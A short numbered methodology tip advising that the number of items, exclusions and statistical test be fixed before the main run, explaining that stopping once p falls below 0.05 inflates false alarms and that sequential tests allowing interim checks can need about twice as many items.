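8. Fix the number of items, the exclusions and the test before the main run. Stopping as soon as the p-value falls below 0.05 produces far more than 5% false alarms, so a researcher who wants to check the results along the way needs a test designed for repeated checks. Kotawala found that one such test required about twice as many items.
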